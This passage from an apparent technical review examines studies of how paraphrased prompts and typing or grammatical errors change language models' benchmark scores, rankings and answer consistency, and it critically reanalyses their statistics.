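Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, reworded only the instruction and left the solved examples alone. They used 200 items from each of 120 tasks, which came from 24 families such as summarization and sentiment analysis. A version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on labelled paraphrases edited each instruction in 26 ways. Five models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, answered every item with the original instruction and each edited version, 3.24 million combinations in all. The few-shot prompts contained three to six examples, some showing wrong answers.

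The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an output shares with a reference answer in the same order. The next table shows the results averaged over the 24 task families and the five models.

| Group of edits | Examples | Mean change in score | Families with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | Modal verbs, word endings | +9.6% | 22 |
| Lexicon | Synonyms, spelling | +0.9% | 11 |
| Lexicon and syntax | Swapping a word for its negated opposite | +1.2% | 14 |
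| Syntax | Active and passive voice, omitted words | −0.4% | 11 |
| Discourse | Punctuation, direct and indirect speech | −1.1% | 11 |
| Others | Additions, deletions, changed order | +2.3% | 13 |

Morphology's apparent lead over the other groups of changes may not be reliable. When Wahle and colleagues compared medians, changes to the lexicon (+1.26%) and syntax (+1.19%) gave the largest gains. In the largest Llama 3 model's results for nine of the 24 families, morphology raised the score while each of the other five groups changed it by exactly 0.0%. Five averages over so many answers would rarely all be exactly zero, so morphology's lead may partly reflect how the averages were calculated.

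The same edit could also help one model and harm another. In summarization, changes in morphology raised the score of Command R+, the largest model, by 23.6% and lowered that of the smaller Llama 3 by 16.4%. Changes in prompt length, word order and vocabulary barely correlated with the score. Wahle and colleagues searched a 350-billion-token collection of web text and found no evidence that better prompts resembled it more closely.

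Wahle and colleagues emphasise a "median gain" of 2.8% to 13.4%, depending on the model, but they calculate it only from the rewordings that beat the original, so it can't be negative. In their example, the model summarises a review of cat food and scores 0.33 with the original instruction. Nine of the 26 rewordings raise the score, two leave it unchanged and 15 lower it to zero. The median score of the nine is 0.67, a gain of 0.34, but the mean over all 26 is about 0.28, which is lower than the original score.

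One of the 15 is the "identity" edit, which should leave the instruction unchanged. The models' outputs were partly random, so part of the apparent effect of wording may be chance. The 26 edits also include a deliberate "non-paraphrase". Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrasing model sometimes made the wrong kind of edit.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked their edits more closely. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 make five kinds of change, and people judged 4,452 of the results. To be accepted, a paraphrase had to make only the requested change, keep the meaning and sound natural. They also built automatic filters and compared them with the human judgements. Precision is the share of the paraphrases a filter accepted that people also accepted. Cohen's kappa measures how closely two people agreed, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for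 the agreement expected by chance.

| Edit | Example | Filter precision | Kappa for GPT-4o and DeepSeek paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | "results of" to "results for" | 88.7% | 0.76 and 0.92 |
| Synonyms | "bought" to "acquired" | 66.6% | 0.23 and 0.16 |
| Voice | "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat" | 42.6% | 0.51 and 0.33 |
| Formal style | "I got" to "I have received" | 92.6% | 0.79 and 0.75 |
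| African American English | "they are walking" to "they walking" | 82.7% | 0.45 and 0.59 |

People rejected more than half of the voice changes that the filter accepted. They also often disagreed with each other about synonyms, mostly over whether a sentence sounded natural, so a better filter wouldn't settle every case.

Chataigner and colleagues then tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on BBQ, a test of social bias. Averaged over the five edits, each model's accuracy changed by at most about 2.2% of its original value on either benchmark. Accuracy on individual subjects changed more. For Gemma3-12B, the strongest model, changing the voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while using synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6%. On BBQ, changing the voice lowered accuracy on questions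 about disability by 7.3% and raised it on questions about sexual orientation by 3.1%.

The algebra result is weak evidence that voice matters. The 12% drop is relative, and MMLU's test set has only 100 questions on abstract algebra. If Gemma3-12B normally got half of them right, the drop amounts to about six questions. The filter was also least reliable for voice changes. Chataigner and colleagues report high p-values for such patterns on MMLU, because answers changed in both directions. Their larger point is still reasonable, since an average over several edits can hide effects that cancel out. But neither study identifies a kind of edit that reliably raises or lowers scores, which fits what Leidinger and colleagues found with hand-written prompts.

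### Rewording a whole benchmark

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. They used GPT-4o mini to write five versions of each question and kept the answer options the same. They then tested 34 models without solved examples and took the most likely option number as each model's answer.

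They built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. They then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, the original score was above this range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the original wording usually gives a higher score, but the drop may be small. Each of the 1,000 scores is an average over thousands of questions, so the scores lie close together, and an original score only slightly higher would fall outside the middle half of them.

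Rewording the questions hardly changed how the models ranked. Lunardi and colleagues compared the rankings on the original and reworded questions using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of models. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that fewer than about 5% of pairs changed places. However, the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording was never likely to reverse the order of models that far apart. The four best models were within three points of each other, and a stable overall ranking gives little assurance about which of two such similar models is better.

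Individual answers were less stable. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of questions. This share fell steadily as Lunardi and colleagues added wordings, regardless of the order. Up to 4.8% of questions got three different answers, and up to 0.8% got all four.

Consistency can also be a sign of a bad model. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51), whereas among larger models the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate (0.79). Six of the weakest models have almost identical scores on nearly every benchmark, all close to 25%. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time.

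Lunardi and colleagues didn't check the paraphrases by hand. They argue that the meaning survived because average accuracy was 54% for both the first and the fifth version, but that comparison can't reveal a fault that all five versions share. They may have introduced one by telling GPT-4o mini that if the text was a sentence fragment, it should "complete it in a natural way". In HellaSwag, the task is to choose how an unfinished passage continues, and a completed passage may no longer fit any of the options. Some of the lower scores may therefore come from damaged questions.

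### The same accuracy with different answers

A benchmark score can stay the same while many answers change. In this invented example, a model answers ten questions in four wordings.

| Question | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B | Rewording C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | right |
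| 7 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

With rewording A, the model gets questions 5 and 6 wrong and questions 7 and 8 right, the reverse of its results with the original wording. Four of the ten results change, but accuracy stays at 60%.

Faghih and colleagues use three measures to separate these cases. Let *cᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with *N* questions and *kᵢ* wordings of question *i*, including the original:

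```
accuracy on all wordings  = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ
average accuracy          = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ
accuracy on any wording   = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ
```

The minimum is 1 only if every wording gets a right answer, and the maximum is 1 if at least one does. In the example, the three measures are 30%, 60% and 80%.

Accuracy on all wordings and accuracy on any wording both depend on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each wording would be right on all four wordings 66% of the time, but on all nine only 39% of the time. So these figures are comparable only between sets of similar size. Lucky guesses also raise accuracy on any wording, as they do the "any template" score that Jiang and colleagues calculated for BERT. They are less likely here because the models write out their answers instead of choosing from a short list.

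Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 to GPT-4.1, on samples of 152 to 1,129 questions from the four benchmarks. They always took the model's most likely output, so random sampling could not cause differences between wordings. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, four LLM judges labelled each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". For the mathematics benchmarks, a program compared the final answers.

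Average accuracy was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. The largest difference was 7.3 points, for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on MATH-500. The other two measures were much further apart:

| Benchmark | Model | Original wording | All wordings | Average | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 31.0% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
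| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 4B | 35.7% | 16.9% | 38.6% | 63.0% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 56.6% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |

GPT-4.1's results on SimpleQA follow the same pattern as the invented example. Faghih and colleagues compared the model's answer to each original question with its most common result across all the wordings. Their reported percentages imply that it answered 398 of 1,040 questions correctly in the original wording. Of these, 45 became wrong or unattempted, while 46 others became correct. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.1 percentage points, although 91 questions switched between correct and not correct.

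By the same comparison, labels changed on up to 23% of questions, including changes from "incorrect" to "not attempted". For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on TruthfulQA, labels changed on 89 of 385 questions, but only 44 changed between correct and not correct, 22 in each direction. On MATH-500, where an answer is either right or wrong, the highest figure was also 23%. This was for the smallest Qwen-3, which lost 18 correct answers and gained 12 out of 129 questions. GPT-4.1's labels changed on 4.9% of questions.

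Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels, which may be too low. If a model is right on some wordings of a question but not all, the set must contain a conflict, so the share of sets with conflicts can't be smaller than the gap between the "any" and "all" measures. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, that gap is 39 points, but the reported share of sets with conflicts is 31%.

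The GSM8K results have a similar problem, with two values for the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly on every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. The higher one can't be right. The model's most common result across wordings was correct for 93.6% of questions. If it had answered 87.2% of questions correctly on every wording, it would have answered another 6.4% correctly on at least half of the wordings. Its average accuracy would then have been at least 90.4%, but it was 89.7%.

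Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent, and *RoParQ* (2025) reports the same tendency for reworded questions from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks. Letting Qwen-3 32B reason at length before answering cut its rate of label changes from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500, but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can correct a calculation but may not help a model recall an obscure fact.

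Faghih and colleagues also had seven models write their own paraphrases of SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six then gave more correct answers, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that paraphrasing can reach knowledge the original wording missed. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence for the researchers' interpretation, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44% to 45%.

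Even GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored information about a user, includes a small check on newer ones. With 50 reworded samples, the failure rate on one of its tests went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are net changes of one and four samples, so more individual results may have flipped.

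### Machine and human paraphrases

None of these studies compared machine paraphrases with human rewordings of the same questions, so there is only indirect evidence about which are easier. Machine rewriting tends to make text more predictable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three current models rewrite personal stories and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the results. The originals averaged 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's versions, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If benchmark questions change in the same way, machine paraphrases may be easier to process than human-written ones. But stories differ from exam questions, and the studies of hand-written prompts found that lower perplexity doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy.

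Machine paraphrases also cover a narrower range of changes. When Chataigner and colleagues let models paraphrase freely, their filters classified most of the results as synonyms or formal style and very few as preposition changes. They narrowed the range further by rejecting paraphrases with more than 2.5 times the perplexity of the original. This removes garbled sentences but could also remove unusual phrasing that a real person might use.

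For such reasons, Faghih and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much wording matters in practice. That would follow if all their paraphrases were sound, but faulty ones inflate the figures. When they also required GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the share of questions on which the model changed its label fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. So the instability of weaker models looks real, while bad paraphrases probably caused a good part of the smaller instability measured in the stronger ones.

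### Memorised questions

Most benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the questions and answers during training, which is called contamination. A model that has memorised a question's exact text could fail when the wording changes, so several studies treat a drop in score after paraphrasing as a sign of memorisation. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found such a drop on ARC for two 7-billion-parameter models and attributed it to memorisation or reliance on surface wording.

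A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries, and found that accuracy fell as the grammar of a paraphrase moved further from the original. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would models finding unusual sentences harder, or the most distant paraphrases being faulty more often. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes versions of MMLU questions that describe a person or thing instead of naming it. The test assumes that a model relying on reasoning alone would score just as well on these versions, but the model must first work out who or what the question is about.

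Faghih and colleagues object that memorisation can't explain why models often fail on a question's original wording and succeed on a paraphrase. That is true of those questions, but it is more informative to compare the number of these gains with the number of losses, where the model succeeds only on the original. Losses should outnumber gains if the model has memorised the original wording, and otherwise the two should be about equal on average. GPT-4.1's 45 losses and 46 gains on SimpleQA show no sign of memorisation. GPT-4o had 66 losses and 30 gains, but it also declined to answer more often after rewording, on 66% of questions instead of 56%, which may explain the imbalance.

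On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower average accuracy on the paraphrases than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This looks more like memorisation, but faulty paraphrases could also explain it. If 7.6% of the paraphrases no longer had the original answer, a model with 94% accuracy could lose up to about 7 points without having memorised anything.

Changing a question's meaning gives a more direct test. *LastingBench* (2025) reworded questions to contradict the originals and allowed models to answer "I don't know". On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the reworded questions. A model that was just unreliable would probably not give the old answer so often, although a model might also have treated the altered wording as a mistake.

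A small drop in score doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean either. Training data can include paraphrases of test questions. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that these also inflate scores, and that searches for matching text miss them. A model trained on several versions of a question might do well on another.

Applying the same paraphrasing procedure to questions written after a model's training ended could help separate memorisation from faulty or harder wording. Any extra drop on the older questions would point to memorisation. Lunardi and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind and found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, but the correlation was only −0.33 over six benchmarks and wasn't significant. All six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020, before the release of any of the 34 models, so none could serve as the unseen control.

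## Adding spelling and grammatical errors to prompts

A good paraphrase is still correct English, but people often make mistakes when they type. They hit the wrong key, leave words out or make grammatical errors typical of learners. The table shows one question in six forms, all with the answer iron.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Which material makes up most of Earth's core? |
| Typing errors | Which materiak makes up most of Eatrh's core? |
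| Missing function words | Material makes most Earth's core? |
| Learner's grammar | What material is making the most part of core of Earth? |
| Dialect | Which material make up most of Earth core? |
| Scrambled word order | Core most which of up makes Earth's material? |

Speakers of African American English often leave off the "s" of "makes" and of "Earth's", so the dialect sentence follows the rules of their dialect and isn't an error, though a learner could write the same words by mistake.

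Most of the evidence concerns typing errors, which a program can add to any benchmark without analysing the sentences. To add realistic grammatical errors, it has to analyse how each sentence is built.

### What a typo does to the tokens

A person reads "youneg" as "young" with an extra letter, but a model receives different tokens for the two spellings. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025), the tokenizer keeps "young" as one token but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg". Neither piece relates to age, so the model has to infer the intended word from the pieces and the context.

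To see how well models do this, Tsuji and colleagues gave them dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that a model had answered correctly, then inserted a random character into the most important word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to 93% with 9 billion and to 95% with 27 billion. Accuracy could only fall, because the test excluded definitions the model had originally got wrong, but it clearly fell less for the larger models.

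The researchers also looked for neurons that respond to typos. As a control, they split correctly spelt words into extra tokens (such as "young" into "y" and "oung") to separate the effect of wrong letters from the effect of having more tokens. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%. It also lowered accuracy on correctly spelt definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair spelling.

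### Typing errors at a known rate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates human typing mistakes. It replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. Long words get more typos than short ones, and numbers get none. On average, people judged that 10.0 out of 15 English sentences with these typos looked natural, compared with 4.8 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

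Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in up to 12 languages, usually with three solved examples. They added typos to the benchmark text but not to the instruction. A typo rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. The table shows how much of its score each instruction-tuned model lost at that rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
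|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust, but this depends on measuring losses as a share of the original score, which is much lower for small models. In points, the smallest and largest Gemma models lost about the same, 2.4 and 2.3.

The task and the language mattered more. At a 10% error rate, scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly fell, at least for Qwen. School arithmetic scores fell sharply at higher rates, with Qwen's dropping from about 40% to about 27% at 70%. Scores in English held up relatively well. At 10%, Gemma's average English score rose from 56.4 to 57.5, while OLMo's fell from 57.5 to 55.8 and Qwen's from 62.3 to 58.8. In Bengali, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score.

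Varying the number of solved examples from zero to five barely changed the loss. The examples don't show what a misspelt word in the new question was meant to be.

Scores also depend on how the typos are generated. On school arithmetic with a 70% typo rate, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 38.8% with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history and 12.0% with random ones. Some of this gap may come from damaged questions, since some of the Wikipedia edits replace one word with another, and a typo in a number can change the correct answer.

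One wrong key can do more damage in Japanese, because people usually type it in Roman letters and software converts the result into Japanese characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) give the example of "tango" ("word"). If it is typed as "hango", the converter turns it into a meaningless mixture of scripts.

They tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had five error-free examples, and the errors affected 10% of the eligible characters or words in the question.

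| Error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Two keys swapped | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide instead of narrow letters and digits | 61.0% |

On everyday common-sense questions alone, swapped keys lowered the average from 84.7% to 73.8% and wrong keys lowered it to 73.0%.

Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that models coped with homophones because the rest of the question gave enough context. In one case, a model still answered correctly after "currently" was replaced with "original sin". But the program could swap only words on a prepared list, and many questions may not have contained any. On the common-sense questions, several models scored exactly the same with all three of the harmless-looking errors as with none, which would be surprising if the errors had changed most of the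 questions.

### Errors and other changes on the same benchmarks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared errors with paraphrases and formatting changes on the same questions. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA (logic problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The eight models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, three sizes of Qwen3 and three Llama models. Newer models have overtaken all eight, but the two commercial ones are much closer to current models than most models in earlier studies.

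The changes fall into four groups:

- word-level errors: typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, and merged or split words
- padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt
- additions: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrases by GPT-4o: changed vocabulary, changed syntax or free rewording

Each word has a 50% chance of being chosen for typos, and each character in a chosen word has a 50% chance of getting one. The runs of spaces appear after about one character in ten and are up to ten spaces long.

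For each group of changes, Romanou and colleagues report the loss from the worst one, averaged over the six benchmarks. Claude lost 6.5 points from word-level errors and 0.4 from paraphrases, while GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7. The separate results suggest a different explanation for the losses. The table shows the points lost when prompts had no solved examples.

| Word-level change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
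|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Deleted function words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Merged words | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Claude's 6.5-point loss came from extra spaces, which are closer to the formatting changes that Sclar and colleagues studied than to spelling mistakes. It lost 4.3 points from typos. Reporting only the worst result also exaggerates the contrast with paraphrases, because there were six word-level changes and only three paraphrases. On average, Claude lost 3.2 points from the word-level changes and 0.1 from the paraphrases. GPT-5 lost 5.5 and 5.0, so error-free paraphrases lowered its score almost as much as errors did.

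GPT-5's results are also odd because it lost at least 3.5 points from every change except padding, even from adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Adding a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt also lowered its score by about 4 points. A fault common to those runs, for example in how the program extracted the answers, would explain such similar losses better than a separate weakness for each change. Typos and deleted words still lowered GPT-5's score about twice as much as the other changes did.

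Solved examples did not reliably protect models from these changes. Typos lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 18.3 points in few-shot prompts and 7.5 in zero-shot ones. The other open models lost 5.9 to 9.0 points with examples and 7.1 to 9.3 without. Some of the open models lost the most points from padding. With quotation marks around a few-shot prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, well below chance, so it must often have failed to produce an answer the program could read.

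Romanou and colleagues also tried two benchmarks on which models write their answers. On GSM8K, word-level errors lowered Qwen3 32B from 65.1% to 50.2% and Llama 3.3 70B from 53.8% to 50.5%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the two models fell from 37.2% and 47.6% to below 2%. The models copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", and the programs didn't run. The HumanEval drop is weak evidence about understanding, since a person continuing a program with misspelt names would also have to choose between repairing and repeating them.

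### Whether the altered questions kept their answers

Romanou and colleagues counted a change as harmless if the original answer stayed correct and the question kept the information needed to find it. They checked the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 altered questions for each change on each benchmark and found only five faults in 2,400 questions. These included breaking up the phrase "greater than" and dropping an "of" or "to" that was needed to make a relation between quantities clear.

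Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 35 questions per change and benchmark, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's in 94% of cases. GPT-5 found almost no faults, so most of the remaining 6% must be questions that the experts thought had lost something important. If 6% of the altered questions had become unanswerable, a model with 79% accuracy could lose up to 4.7 points on those alone, which is about as much as Claude lost from typos and from deleted words. The experts' sample may have included deliberately bad items, as the separate check on paraphrases did, and the true share of faults would then be smaller.

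Deleting function words is the most worrying of these changes, because quantifiers and negations can count as function words. The paper doesn't print its list of function words, but the English list in NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit, contains "no", "not", "few", "most", "some" and "all". Using that list would remove the "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?", and the evaluator would then mark the right answer to the changed question as wrong.

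Judging from the meaning check, the program probably keeps negations. GPT-5 examined 600 questions with deleted words, and exam questions often ask which option is not true, so removing "not" should have produced more than five faults, unless GPT-5 overlooked some faults. The check is less informative about "most" and "few". Many questions, including the one about Earth's core, would keep their meaning without "most", but a question that asks whether few or most members of a group have some property would not.

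### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

To capture the changes in individual answers that an average hides, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the item and *P* the version of the prompt:

```
Var(Y)      = Var_D( E_P[Y | D] )  +  E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ]
              differences between     changes within an item
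              items                   from prompt to prompt

brittleness = E_D[ Var_P(Y | D) ] / Var(Y)
```

Between-item variance is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. If the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others, within-item variance is large. For a question the model gets right in a share *p* of versions, the within-item variance is p(1 − p).

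In the invented example of ten questions in four wordings, accuracy was always 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model answered two questions correctly in three of the four wordings, so each has a variance of 0.1875. It answered three questions correctly in two of the four, so each has a variance of 0.25. The results for the other five never changed, so their variance is zero. The average across the ten questions is 0.1125, and brittleness is therefore 0.1125 / 0.24, or 47%.

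By this measure, prompt changes accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The measure is a share of the total variance, not of the score, and the total variance shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right half the time has a brittleness of 51%. A model that always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and gets the other ten right half the time, has a brittleness of only 10%, even though its results vary on five times as many questions.

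Guessing has a similar effect, because a model that doesn't know an answer may pick a different option whenever the text changes. MMLU and GPQA had the highest brittleness of the benchmarks, at more than half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that most models already know the material, so the remaining differences between them are in robustness. That could be true of MMLU, but GPQA is a very hard test, and guessing seems at least as likely an explanation there.

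Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the prompt's share also includes any randomness in the models' output. They therefore call it an upper bound. The share also depends on which changes they chose, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

### Rankings and written reasoning

A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, exchanging two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. With typos, the correlation averaged 0.82 for zero-shot prompts, about the effect of three such exchanges, and 0.95 for few-shot prompts. Quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt changed the order most, with zero-shot correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Few-shot rankings were more stable under nearly all the changes, even though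 few-shot scores fell about as much as zero-shot scores.

Letting Claude write out its reasoning helped little when Romanou and colleagues added typos and extra spaces to questions and deleted function words. Reasoning raised accuracy on clean questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the average loss caused by errors from 2.8 points to 2.4. A GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning about 2 points lower out of 100 when the question contained errors.

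Claude's accuracy in this test is far above the 78.6% it averaged over the six benchmarks, and it loses about half as much accuracy. The reasoning test appears to pool all the questions, so MMLU, the largest benchmark, dominates. It also leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Either difference could make the same model seem less sensitive to errors in the prompt.

### Errors chosen to do damage

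The most often quoted figures for typos come from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which looked for the most harmful typos. The study altered the instruction and left the items unchanged. Its programs tried many edits, going through a dataset about 100 times on average, and kept those that lowered the score. Real users don't choose their typos that way, so the results describe the worst case rather than the effect of a typical error.

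Zhu and colleagues report a relative loss. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formula, which in its simplest form is:

```
drop rate = 1 − (score with altered prompt / score with original prompt)
```

The drop rate is relative to the starting score, so a 20-point fall is a drop rate of 25% if the score started at 80% and 50% if it started at 40%.

| Kind of attack | Average drop rate |
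|---|---|
| Typing errors (two programs) | 21% and 17% |
| Synonyms and similar words (two programs) | 31% and 33% |
| Irrelevant text at the end (two programs) | 12% and 11% |
| Prompts written in other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

The paper's text gives 39% for synonyms, which doesn't match its table. The averages combine models that differed widely. The overall drop rate was 69% for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open chat models, but 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was tested only on prompts that had already worked against ChatGPT, so its figure is hard to compare with the rest. Zhu and colleagues attacked the three highest-scoring of ten prompts of each type. Some of those probably scored highest by luck, so almost any change would have lowered their scores.

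Such details get lost when others cite the figures. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, attribute drops of "roughly 20% to 33%" to typos or grammatical errors. But the 33% drop came from synonyms, and none of the attacks was designed to produce grammatical errors.

Lou and Shin ran a small test with random typos in 100 multiple-choice law questions. Accuracy generally fell for three small OpenAI models, but more frequent typos did not always cause a larger drop. With so few questions, differences of several points could be due to chance. Typos can also reverse an instruction. In their sample question, the instruction to select the statements that do not apply became "lease select ll statements taht do nt apply", and a model that misses the damaged "not" will look for the statements that do apply.

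Solved examples reduced the effect of PromptRobust's attacks, with an average drop rate of about 33% in zero-shot prompts and 21% in few-shot ones. Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit, probably because their typos were in the items. When only the instruction is damaged, the examples still show what the task is.

### Errors in a translation instruction

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, also put errors only in the instruction, but modelled them on what people write. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four instructions from a translation competition and 500 passages in each of three language pairs. The chance of a misspelling ranged from 0% to 40% per character. In phrasing modelled on language learners, a request for a translation became "Make this text in" followed by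 the target language.

The researchers measured how strongly translation quality correlated with the similarity between the original instruction and the version with errors. A correlation near 1 means quality fell steadily as the instruction got worse, and one near 0 means the errors made no consistent difference.

| Errors in the instruction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Random letters | 0.77 |
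| Misspellings based on sound | 0.75 |
| Casual wording with misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings and typos | 0.49 |
| Learner phrasing with misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | 0.44 |
| Learner phrasing | 0.18 |

Spelling errors mattered more for translation quality than changes in phrasing did. For one of the four instructions, learner phrasing gave a correlation of −0.67, meaning that translations tended to improve as the instruction's wording moved further from the original. For another, common misspellings had almost no correlation with quality (−0.01). The correlations don't measure how much quality was lost, but Schmidtová and colleagues found that the choice of instruction affected quality more than most realistic errors did.

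The translations often stayed much the same. Scores fell because models added comments, repeated the source text or answered in the wrong language. A person can pick out a translation surrounded by comments, but an automatic measure compares the whole reply with the reference. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

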